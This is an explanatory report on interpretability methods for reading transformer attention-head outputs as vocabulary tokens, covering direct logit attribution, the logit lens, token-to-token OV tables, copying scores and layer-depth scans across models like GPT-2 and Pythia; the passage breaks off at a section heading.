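# Do Attention Heads Write Vocabulary Tokens? Reading Head Outputs Through the Unembedding at Different Depths

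## What does it mean to read an attention head's output as tokens?

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier places in the text to the current one. GPT-2 small, a much-studied OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. At each place in the text, a head outputs a vector, a list of several hundred numbers even in a small model, which a person can't interpret just by looking at them.

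Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the individual parts of a neural network compute, have a simple way around this. Every such model ends with a matrix that converts its last internal state into one score per vocabulary entry. Researchers can apply that matrix to a single head's vector and sort the scores to get a ranked list of tokens. Some heads produce lists of place names, while others produce tokens with no clear pattern. How far such a list can be trusted depends on arithmetic that the model already does.

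### From text to scores

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, normally of about 50,000 entries. A lookup table called the embedding maps each token to a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running state that the model keeps for each position in the text. Every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

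Most layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* illustrates how the two work together with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Early layers compute, at the position of "Tower", that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A head at the position of "in" then attends to "Tower" and copies the location across. This account of recall is hypothetical, but it shows why one would expect to find "Paris" in a head's output.

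After the last layer, the final norm brings the residual stream to a standard size. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean. Many newer ones, including Llama 2, use the simpler RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square of the entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The unembedding matrix W_U holds one vector u_t for each token t. The token's logit is the dot product of u_t with the normalised state, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

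### How one head comes apart from the others

Elhage and colleagues describe what a head does in three steps. First, for each position up to the current one, the head multiplies the residual stream by a value matrix W_V to get a short value vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then averages these vectors, weighted by how much it attends to each position, to get a vector r. Finally, it multiplies r by an output matrix to get a vector the size of the residual stream.

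Standard code hides the third step. It joins the averages of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix, W_O, so the heads seem to blend before anything reaches the residual stream. They do not. Cut W_O into slices W_1, W_2 and so on, one for each head, and the multiplication falls apart into a sum:

W_O · [r_1; r_2; …; r_H] = W_1 r_1 + W_2 r_2 + … + W_H r_H

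This follows from the ordinary rule for multiplying a row by a column. The row (2, 3) times the column (3, 4) is 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18, so the two products can be computed separately and then added. Each term W_h r_h is the output o of one head, a full-sized vector that the head adds to the residual stream independently of the other heads. If the layer has an output bias, all heads share it, and it is not part of any one head's output.

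In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested Pythia-1.4b, an open research model with 24 layers of 16 heads, on prompts that contradict what it learned in training. For example, one prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. For each of the 384 heads, they used the matching slice of W_O to compute the head's output, then took its dot products with the unembedding vectors of "Warsaw" and "London". The difference between the two dot products shows which answer the head's output favors and by how much.

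A head applies W_V and then immediately its slice of W_O, so the product of the two, the OV matrix W_OV, determines what the head writes for any given input. This means a head can be read from its weights without a prompt. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) does this with a table of scores from each token to every other.

### Splitting a logit into shares

Since every component only ever adds to the residual stream, the final state x is a plain sum: the embedding, plus all head outputs, plus all MLP outputs. Write o_c for the contribution of component c, whatever kind it is, and s for the number by which the final norm divides. Leaving the learned gain aside, the logit of token t is

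logit(t) = u_t · x / s = Σ_c (u_t · o_c) / s

The second step uses only the fact that a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same decomposition without the norm. Each term is one component's share of the logit, and researchers call the procedure direct logit attribution.

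A model with three dimensions, two heads and no MLP can illustrate this. The embedding contributes (1, 0, 0), head A contributes (0, 2, 0) and head B contributes (0, −0.5, 1), so the final state is (1, 1.5, 1). Its root mean square, s, is the square root of 4.25/3, or about 1.19. Three tokens have the vectors u_Paris = (0, 1, 0), u_Rome = (0, 0.5, 0.5) and u_the = (1, 0, 0). The shares are as follows.

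| Token | Embedding | Head A | Head B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 1.68 | −0.42 | 1.26 |
| Rome | 0 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| the | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

The model predicts Paris because of head A, and it does so with or without head B. Head B's largest effect on any token is to lower Paris's logit by 0.42. It also raises Rome's by 0.21, and together these changes cut Paris's lead over Rome from 0.84 to 0.21. B's ranking puts Rome first, "the" second and Paris third, so anyone who looked only at its top token would label it a head that writes "Rome" and miss its larger effect on Paris.

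The term s in the formula depends on the whole final state, so it would change if a component were removed. Deleting B from the example raises the root mean square to 1.29, which makes the logit of Paris 1.55 instead of the 1.68 that subtraction predicts. Direct logit attribution treats s as a constant. It breaks down the sum that the model computed, but it does not exactly predict the result of deleting a component, even when there are no later layers that the deletion could affect.

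Elhage and colleagues show that the division is the only part of the norm that varies from one input to the next. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and the learned gain and bias fold into the neighbouring weights. The division rescales every share by the same factor. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which scores heads by what they add to an answer's logit, this factor is roughly constant across heads at one prediction step but differs between steps. The division is therefore not a problem for ranking heads within a single prediction, but it makes comparing raw sizes across predictions less reliable.

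Some researchers leave out the scale. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off just as John is handing someone a drink. The correct next word is "Mary". They scored a head for a name by taking the dot product of the head's output with that name's unembedding vector, and acknowledged in a footnote that the final norm leaves these products wrongly scaled. More complicated corrections gave similar correlations and scatter plots, so leaving out the scale made little difference for their purpose.

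With the scale in place, the contributions nearly add up to the total in practice. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits a margin of 4.31 logits between two candidate tokens into shares for the embedding and each layer's update, and the shares sum to 0.04 more than the margin, an error of about 1%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that the split is exact for RMSNorm when the gain is multiplied into the token vectors, and uses it to identify which heads account for an answer that the model picks up from labelled examples in the prompt. In a Qwen model, 14 heads carried half of the direct change in the answer's margin and 46 carried 80%. In SmolLM3, another open model, eight heads carried half and 45 carried 80%. In both models, a few heads account for much of the direct change, and many others contribute small shares.

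### The logit lens

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies W_U to vectors from the middle of a model. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the final norm and the unembedding as if the model ended there, which gives a full distribution over next tokens. On GPT-2, these early predictions moved gradually towards the final one and often came close to it well before the last layer. This can work partly because each layer adds to the same vector, so the model doesn't need to change coordinates between layers, though nothing prevents it from doing so. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that the reading may be less accurate where the representation rotates from layer to layer, and also for components within a layer, including attention heads.

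*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents direct logit attribution as an extension of the logit lens, with a head's output in place of the residual stream. The residual stream at a middle layer is a running sum that later layers add to before W_U maps it to logits. A head's output is only one term in that sum. It may correct an earlier term or carry a signal for a later head, so there is no general reason to expect it to look like a prediction.

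The recipes also differ in how they handle normalisation, which affects interpretation. The formulas in *Summing Up the Facts* normalise each head's output by its own size. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) skips normalisation and applies a softmax to the raw scores. It uses this method to compare what head 8 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small writes for a prompt that needs one fact and for a matching prompt that needs two facts chained together. It calls the method a preliminary tool because representations may drift between layers.

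Head B shows what a softmax can do to a weak signal. Feed its three shares from the table into one and Rome gets 43%, slightly more than the 41% that the whole model gives to Paris. Normalise B by its own size first and the figure rises to 50%. The order of the tokens is the same either way, but the second recipe has thrown away the fact that B's output is smaller than A's. (Skipping the norm in a real model can change the order too, because the learned gain goes with it.)

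### What would count as writing tokens

Multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by any vector of the right length gives a score for every token, so even random noise produces a full ranking of the vocabulary. The top score can also look impressive by chance. If a random vector's scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 50,000 would be around four standard deviations above the average. The statement that a head "projects to vocabulary tokens" is therefore true of every head in every model, and so gives no information about any particular head.

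People who say that a head writes tokens usually mean one of three stronger claims: its top tokens form a pattern, those tokens agree with the model's prediction, or removing the head changes the prediction. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A head is token-readable if a human rater recognises a pattern in its highest-scoring tokens, or if those tokens fit a word relation chosen beforehand, such as country and capital. These tokens can reflect only a small part of what the head wrote. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding vectors occupy a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the space for passing information between layers. A head could write nearly all of its output to that space and still produce a recognisable list of tokens from the rest. Some heads, called suppression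 heads, lower the logits of particular tokens, so their pattern appears in the lowest-scoring tokens instead.

A head's output meets the agreement criterion only if the tokens it promotes are the ones the model goes on to predict. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small whose output has a clear pattern but fails on agreement. In the sentence about Mary and John, heads L10H7 and L11H10 (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10, counting from zero) attend to names and lower their logits, including that of the correct name, which the model is about to predict. The pattern is clear because, with the sign of their OV matrix reversed, such heads put the name they attend to among the top five tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head.

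A list of tokens can't show whether the head matters to the prediction, which takes an intervention to test. Later heads and MLPs may amplify or cancel what a head wrote, so this report treats its direct and total effects separately further on. Yu and colleagues intervened on head 7 in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b, the head that most strongly promoted memorised capitals. They multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, which shrinks the head's output and reverses its direction. Over 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that followed the false statement in the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that gave the true capital fell from 43% to 4%. This head was also readable as tokens, since many of the top tokens were geographical when they decoded the main directions in which it can write.

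The same paper describes a second memory head whose tokens were harder to interpret. Rescaling that head changed the model's answers in much the same way, which weakens the case for reading heads through the unembedding.

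## How is a head's token signal measured?

Researchers can measure a head's token signal by running the model and scoring the vector the head writes at one position in one text. They can also use the weights alone to work out what the head would write for any token, including tokens it never attends to in practice. The two methods can give different results for the same head, and each method's results also depend on several technical choices.

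### Measures from a running model

The simplest measure is the logit share from direct logit attribution, u_t · o / s, for a token t chosen in advance. Elhage and colleagues computed it without the scale s at each position in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, using the next token as t. They were studying an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so its share should be high where the text repeats itself.

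A single token's share can mislead because a head may raise the right token and competing tokens together. Subtracting one token's share from another's, which gives (u_t − u_t′) · o / s, removes whatever the two have in common. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer, two heads and an eight-token vocabulary on a symbolic version of the Mary and John task. The model always picks the name that the prompt doesn't repeat. One head's output lined up best with the sum of the two names' vectors, so it raised both names, while the other's lined up best with the difference between them. When the model adds the two outputs, the wrong name roughly cancels. The right name's share alone would not have separated these roles, since both heads raise that name.

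The difference depends on which token the researcher compares against. In the earlier three-token example, head A adds 0.84 to Paris's lead over Rome but 1.68 to its lead over "the".

When the relevant tokens aren't known in advance, researchers usually rank the whole vocabulary and keep the k highest tokens, or the k lowest for a possible suppression head. This list doesn't show how strongly the head wrote, and it omits nearly all of the vocabulary.

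Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, turned such lists into a number. A head's output is a weighted sum of fixed directions, the columns of its slice of W_O, and each direction has its own list of top tokens. They ran GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, on 60 film reviews. At each layer and position they took the m most heavily weighted directions and computed

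R_k = (top-k tokens of the layer's output that also appear in at least one direction's top k) / k

with k set to 100. Two lists of 100 tokens drawn at random from 50,000 would share only 0.2 tokens on average. That is too easy a comparison, because some tokens recur in many lists from the same model. Dar and colleagues instead compared each set of directions with a hidden state picked at random from elsewhere in the run. They concluded that the lists reflect the matching layer output "at least to some extent".

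The same formula works for a whole head if the head's single list replaces the pooled lists. The formula can also compare a head with the model's final output instead of the layer's output. Only the comparison with the final output helps show whether the head matches the model's prediction.

A logit share can also be split by where the head got its information. The head's output is a sum over source positions j, each with an attention weight α_j and a value vector v_j, so

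u_t · o = Σ_j α_j (u_t · W_O v_j)

where W_O is the head's own slice. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on "France". If the term in brackets is 0.1 for the first token and 6 for "France", their contributions to the logit of "Paris" are 0.08 and 1.2. An attention map would give the opposite impression. This can happen in real models, since Elhage and colleagues note that heads with nothing to find often rest on a default token whose value vector is small.

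Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, sum these terms over stretches of a prompt. In one example, the system instruction is to answer in English and the user instruction is to answer in French. For each head, the sum over each instruction shows how much that instruction contributes to the logit of the answer's first token. Their formula ignores the final norm.

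All of these measures leave out what later layers do with a head's output. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W_U(o + R(o)), where R is everything the rest of the model computes after the head writes. These measures include only the direct part, W_U o.

### Measures from the weights

Suppose a head attends only to token i and reads only its embedding e_i. The head then writes W_OV e_i, which gives token t a score of u_t · W_OV e_i. The scores for all pairs of tokens form the matrix W_U W_OV W_E, with one row per scored token and one column per attended token. In the notation where vectors are rows and E is the embedding matrix, this becomes E W_OV W_U, with the rows and columns swapped.

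Elhage and colleagues derived this table for models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. If we ignore normalisation and hold the attention weights fixed, what the head adds to the logits in these models is exactly the weighted average of the table's rows. In deeper models, the table covers only the path from the embedding through this one head to the output. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search it for large values or summarise it.

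In a toy model with three dimensions and three tokens, the embeddings of Mary, France and Paris are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their unembedding vectors are u_Mary = (1, 0, 0), u_France = (0, 1, 0) and u_Paris = (0, 1, 1). The head's OV matrix maps (x, y, z) to (2x, 0, 3y − z). If the head attends to France, it writes (0, 0, 3), and the score for Paris is 0 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.

| Attended token | Head writes | Score for Mary | Score for France | Score for Paris |
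|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| France | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The head copies Mary, since attending to Mary raises Mary's own logit. Copying always appears as a positive number on the diagonal. The 3 in the row for France is off the diagonal and represents a relation, from a country to its capital. The head suppresses Paris, so the diagonal entry for Paris is negative. A list of top tokens would miss this suppression, as with head B earlier.

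The table leaves out attention, so it can't show whether a head attends to the right tokens. Before training the two-head model, Adhikari tried one with a single head. In its table, each name strongly raised its own logit and slightly lowered the others, a clear case of copying. But the head attended about equally to both names in the prompt, and the model gave each a probability of about 50%.

#### Rewriting the whole model in tokens

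Dar and colleagues extended the table into a framework for all of a transformer's weight matrices. Multiplying a hidden state x by the embedding matrix E gives a vector of token scores, and a matrix E′ with EE′ = I would turn those scores back into x. Inserting EE′ anywhere in the model's equations therefore leaves the result unchanged. In their framework, a head's OV matrix becomes E′ W_OV E, which maps token scores to token scores.

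In practice, the transpose of E replaces E′. Many matrices satisfy EE′ = I, and the standard choice is the pseudo-inverse. However, a person reads only the top k entries, and the pseudo-inverse recovers the original vector poorly from those entries alone. The transpose does better in GPT-2 medium. Because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, using the transpose turns the formula back into the token-to-token table.

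Dar and colleagues found that some of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads have largest entries that follow geography, spelling or parts of speech. For head 1 in layer 18, they list pairs such as "Anne" and "woman", or "Marie" and "women". They picked these heads by hand, so the examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

Their other tests don't depend on a person seeing a pattern. They took two BERT models trained from different random starting points and tried to match their layers. When the weights were expressed as token scores, each layer tended to match the same layer in the other model. Without the conversion to token scores, the matching looked random. The result is encouraging, although BERT's output stage is not linear and the theory doesn't strictly cover it. They also used token scores to pass hidden states from one GPT-2 model into another, but the resulting sentiment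 classifier was clearly better than chance in only three of 11 runs.

One of their findings fits poorly with the idea that heads write in tokens. They fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 on film reviews and projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. Changes to the query, key and value matrices, and to the first MLP matrix, often gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Changes to W_O and the second MLP matrix did not, even though these matrices write to the residual stream.

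#### Starting after the first MLP

Heads beyond the first layer never read a bare embedding, because the first layer has already added to it. A variant of the table therefore replaces e_i with m_i, the token's state after the first MLP, so the score becomes u_t · W_OV m_i. Wang and colleagues did this in their copying test on suppression heads. Because the MLP is not linear, the table is no longer a product of weight matrices, but it still has one row per token. m_i may be closer than e_i to what a middle-layer head reads, but it leaves out everything added after the first layer.

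#### Summarising copying in one number

Elhage and colleagues wanted to detect copying without reading billions of entries. They used the table's eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a weighted set of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue λ is that multiple. If λ is positive, attending to tokens in the set raises the logits of the same set. If it is negative, the head lowers them. The copying score is

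Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|

The measure ranges from −1 to 1 and should be close to zero for a random matrix, because positive and negative eigenvalues balance. Adhikari states this formula explicitly but calls it the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which is imprecise because a fraction of eigenvalues can't be negative. By this kind of measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models were copying heads.

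The eigenvalues of the small table above are 2, 0 and −1. Their sum is 1 and the sum of their absolute values is 3, so the score is 0.33. The largest entry, the link from France to Paris, does not affect the score, even if it is raised from 3 to 300. Detecting relations requires a different test, such as the one in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, which checks the table against word pairs chosen beforehand.

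A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the head copies every token either. A two-token table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases and treat the score as strong evidence of copying on average. They also point out that copying has no sharp boundary, since heads in somewhat larger models pass on properties like gender or tense without copying any particular word.

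The score takes little compute. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so reordering the factors gives a 64 × 64 matrix to work with instead of one with 50,000 rows.

#### Projecting tokens onto a head

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, work in the other direction. Instead of sending a vector from the head to the vocabulary, they ask how much of each token's vector lies in the space that the head can write to. In GPT-2 small a head can write in only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. If P is the projection onto that space, after the final norm's adjustments, and ū is the average unembedding vector, the score of token t is the length of

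P (u_t − ū) / ‖u_t − ū‖

A score of 1 means the token's centred vector lies entirely within the subspace the head can write to, and 0 means none of it does. The head in the small example writes only in the first and third dimensions. If we skip the centring for simplicity, Mary scores 1, France 0 and Paris 0.71.

A length has no sign, so Paris would score 0.71 whether the head raised or lowered its logit. The method also weights every direction equally, including those along which the head writes very little. It can therefore find tokens that a head could affect, but it can't distinguish a copying head from a suppression head. Yamagiwa and colleagues apply the same projection to the query, key and value weights to find which tokens a head is sensitive to when it reads.

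The table below lists what each measure requires and what question it can answer.

| Measure | Formula | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit share | u_t · o / s | Prompt and one token | How much did the head directly add to this token? |
| Share difference | (u_t − u_t′) · o / s | Prompt and two tokens | Which of the two did it favour? |
| Top-k list | k largest values of u_t · o | Prompt | Which tokens did it raise most? |
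| Top-k overlap | Shared tokens / k | Prompt | Do those tokens match the layer's or model's output? |
| Source split | α_j (u_t · W_O v_j) | Prompt and one token | Which position did the share come from? |
| Token-to-token table | u_t · W_OV e_i, or with m_i | Weights | What would it write if it attended to token i? |
| Copying score | Σλ / Σ abs(λ) | Weights | Do tokens tend to raise themselves? |
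| Subspace projection | Length of the projected token vector | Weights | Which tokens could it affect? |

### Choices that change the answer

#### The norm's scale

Instead of holding s fixed, one can remove the head's output, recompute s and measure how the logits change. The two methods gave different results for head B in the earlier example. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares them head by head and finds that they disagree in GPT-2 small but agree in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

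The same work tested attribution patching, a fast approximation to experiments that swap activations inside a model. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the approximation, which suggests that the softmax in attention and the non-linear MLPs cause most of its errors. For measuring a head's total effect, the choice of s is therefore probably a smaller problem than the layers after the head.

The scale matters most for a component whose output W_U maps to zero. GPT-2 has neurons, known as entropy neurons, that regulate the model's confidence by writing such vectors. The share of such a component is zero for every token when s is fixed, but its effect appears when s is recomputed, because a longer final state means a larger divisor and smaller logits.

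#### Learned gains and biases

Leaving out the final norm's learned gain can change which token ranks first. Suppose a head writes (1, 0.9), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. Without the gain, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9, so A ranks first. With a gain of (0.5, 1), A's score drops to 0.5 and B's stays at 0.9, so B ranks first.

LayerNorm also adds a learned bias β, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. This adds u_t · β to each token's logit whatever the prompt, so it isn't part of any head's output. Some models also have a bias in the value vectors. Attention weights sum to one, so this bias adds the same vector to a head's output wherever the head attends. Leaving it in can put the same tokens in a head's lists for unrelated prompts. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying models, merges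 the norm's parameters into the next layer's weights and moves value biases into the output bias.

The use of LayerNorm before projection varies even within a single paper. Dar and colleagues apply it to hidden states but not to weights, because omitting it for weights worked well in their experiments.

#### A constant on every logit

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Such a constant arises when all unembedding vectors have a common component. It does not affect a ranking or the difference between two tokens' logits, but it does affect single shares and the copying score.

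For example, adding 3 to each score in the row for Paris in the small example changes the row to (3, 3, 2), so attending to Paris now appears to raise Paris. The predictions don't change, but the copying score rises from 0.33 to 0.48. Subtracting the average unembedding vector ū from every u_t removes the problem, and TransformerLens offers this as a processing step.

#### Tokens with long vectors

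A dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. If token A's vector has length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 with a head output of length 1, its score is 1.5. Token B's vector, with length 2 and a cosine of 0.6, scores 1.2, even though its direction is closer to the output's. Tokens with long vectors can therefore appear near the top or bottom of the lists for many unrelated heads.

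Yamagiwa and colleagues divide by length for this reason, and they found that it ranks hard-to-interpret tokens lower. They subtract the average first to preserve information about how likely the model is to generate each token. Dividing by length makes the lists easier to read, but the result is no longer a logit share. The model doesn't divide by length, so if a head raises an odd token that has a long vector, the raw score is the accurate one.

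#### What to compare a head with

For weight-based measures, the natural baseline is a random matrix or subspace. A random matrix should have a copying score near zero. A random 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would give a typical token a projection score of about 0.29, the square root of 64/768, so a score of 0.3 is about what chance would produce. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly use random subspaces to judge how much two heads overlap. Their overlap measure has a maximum of 64 in this model, and two random subspaces would average about 5.3.

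Comparing a head with a random matrix tests only whether training gave the head any structure, which is an easy test to pass. Comparing it with the average head in the same model tests whether it is unusual. Wang and colleagues' copying test does this for suppression heads. The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. When 10 of 12 heads copy, a copying head differs greatly from a random matrix but hardly at all from the average head. Neither baseline corrects for picking the best-looking of several hundred heads, so the researcher also needs to report how all of them scored.

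#### Logits and probabilities

Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but if the probability is already 99%, it rises only to 99.9%. So heads with equal logit shares can have different effects on the probability. There is also no unique way to divide a change in probability between heads. Suppose a token starts at 1% and two heads each add 2 to its logit, with all other logits unchanged. Together they raise its probability to about 36%. The head counted first accounts for 6 percentage points of the increase and the other for 29, although both added the same amount to the logit.

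Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, settles the order by following the layers. The method reads a token's probability from the residual stream at a series of chosen layers, as the logit lens does, and credits each layer with the change since the previous reading:

IG_L = p(h_L) − p(h_(L−1))

Here h_L is the state at the L-th chosen layer, and p includes the final norm and the softmax. The starting point is the average hidden vector over the sequence. When the changes are added, all intermediate terms cancel, leaving exactly the final probability minus the starting one. Nguyen arrives at this through integrated gradients, which adds up small changes along a path between two states, but for a single probability the sum is the difference between the probabilities at the two ends.

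Nguyen reads Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at layers 12 to 16 on the sentence "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For "capital", 0.96 of the probability is present by layer 12. Layer 14 then removes 0.08, and layer 15 restores it. The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" in two, and for the second piece 0.59 comes from layer 16 alone. The amount credited to a layer depends on which layers are read. Layer 12 gets 0.96 for "capital" only because it is the first reading after the baseline, and the increase may have happened anywhere in the layers before it.

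IG-Lens divides the probability among layers, not heads. Extending it to heads would bring back the problem of order, because all the heads in a layer add their outputs at once. IG-Lens also ignores how later layers use what an earlier one wrote. Nguyen proposes disabling layers to test whether the prediction depends on the ones IG-Lens credits, but reports no results from that test.

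## At what depth do heads write readable tokens?

In the language models researchers have scanned, most readable heads are in the middle and upper layers. The first layers contain few, and the share usually falls in the last layers. This pattern holds across the scans, but the number of heads counted as readable varies widely because each scan uses its own definition.

### Testing every head for known word relations

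In the broadest scan, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (December 2024), Elhelo and Geva introduced a method called MAPS and used it to check every head of six models for 20 word relations. Some relations need factual knowledge, such as country to capital, and others need grammar, such as adjective to comparative. The rest are translations from English or simple operations, such as word to first letter. The models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

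MAPS uses the token-to-token table of what a head would write for each token it might attend to. For the pair France and Paris, Elhelo and Geva looked up the scores that the head gives to all tokens when it attends to France. They counted a hit if Paris was among the k highest. The head's score for the relation is

φ = (pairs whose target is in the top k) / (all pairs)

By their definition, a head implements a relation if φ is at least 15%. Pythia's tokenizer leaves 32 usable country-capital pairs, so five hits are enough to meet this threshold.

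For most relations, k was 10 in the models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and 25 in the Llama models, which have about 130,000. In both cases, a random ranking would put the target in the top k about 0.02% of the time. For copying, k was stricter, at 1 and 3 respectively, and the chance rates again nearly match.

Elhelo and Geva repeated the test on each head's lowest-scoring tokens to find suppression heads. Between 20% and 36% of the heads they classified suppress the targets of at least one relation.

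They also ran the test on random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as the real OV matrices in each layer. No random matrix passed in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed, while 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads did. The 15% threshold therefore separates trained heads from noise well.

A high φ doesn't prove that the head responds to its input, though. Suppose a head put the same ten capitals at the top of its list whatever it attended to. If all ten were among the 32 targets, it would score 31% and pass as a country-to-capital head. A fixed list would pass even more easily for relations with few possible answers, such as noun to pronoun. Such a head would still write readable tokens, so the problem affects the relation labels more than the depth profile.

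Across the models, the heads that passed were mostly in the middle and upper layers. About four fifths of the heads in GPT-2 xl implement none of the 20 relations, though many of them may implement something that wasn't on the list.

#### Do the weights predict what heads write?

The table leaves out attention, so Elhelo and Geva also ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output at the last position onto the vocabulary. They computed φ from those lists and compared it with the φ computed from the weights.

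In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations when the head was forced to attend only to the word in question. With normal attention, the correlations for name copying (0.95) and country to capital (0.85) stayed the same, but the correlation for word to last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Some drops were larger in other models. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

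Many of the low correlations were for relations that no head implements well. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best head for mapping a job to its workplace, such as chef to kitchen, got only 10% of the pairs right, and the correlation for that relation was about 0.45. For three of the models, Elhelo and Geva also tested source words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. The correlations were similar or higher in 53 of 64 comparisons, so the scores aren't limited to single-token words.

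Head L8H11 in GPT-2 small shows how much attention can matter. Its weights give it a name-copying score of 0.88, but it copied only 23% of the names on the "document" prompt, compared with 92% on a prompt that lists "John->John" and "Donna->Donna" before a new name. Whether a head looks readable in a running model can therefore depend on the text.

Both scores use the same unembedding matrix, so these correlations show that the weights predict the list, but they don't show that the list describes the head's function. Each correlation also pools all layers, so it doesn't show whether the weights predict the lists of early heads as accurately as those of late heads.

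#### What happened when they removed the heads

Removing heads gives more direct evidence of what they do. In Pythia 12B, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring country-to-capital heads to zero at the last position of prompts such as "The capital of France is". Accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 0.95.

The random heads came from anywhere in the model and may have included more early heads than the relation heads did, so depth could explain part of the difference. The control tasks make this unlikely for capitals, because accuracy on other relations stayed at about 0.90 after the country-to-capital heads were removed. The evidence is weaker for comparatives, where accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.20 on the task itself but also from 0.92 to 0.63 on the control tasks.

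The result for capitals required removing 75 heads, although only 31 pass the 15% threshold, so the heads that matter may include many with weak scores. Not every relation depended on its heads. Removing 154 noun-to-pronoun heads from Llama-3.1 70B left accuracy at 0.98.

### Looking for any pattern at all

A fixed list of relations can't find a function that nobody thought to include. For GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, which have 2,224 heads between them, Elhelo and Geva also looked for patterns of any kind. They first ranked all tokens by how strongly the head amplifies them:

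σ_t = ‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖

For each of the 30 tokens with the highest σ, they listed the five tokens that the head promotes most. Then they gave the 30 lists to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to describe the pattern or to answer that none was clear.

Dar and colleagues instead took the largest entries in the whole table. This selection favours tokens with long vectors, and its entries may all come from a few rows. The two selections overlapped by an average of 1% in GPT-2 xl, so two researchers could read the same head from its weights and look at almost entirely different tokens.

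GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. Several of the examples come from around the middle of a model or a little later:

| Head | Depth | Attended token | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, L15H3 | 47% | Roosevelt | 1943, 1941, 1936 |
| Pythia 6.9B, L16H11 | 50% | weeks | months, summer, season |
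| GPT-2 xl, L26H2 | 54% | Jedi | lightsaber, Kenobi, droid |
| Pythia 6.9B, L22H13 | 69% | retinal | eye, ocular, eyes |

Few of these heads would pass a test for capitals or comparatives, but it is easy to see what each head's tokens have in common. This is the main reason the open-ended search finds so many more readable heads than the list of relations does.

#### How reliable GPT-4o was

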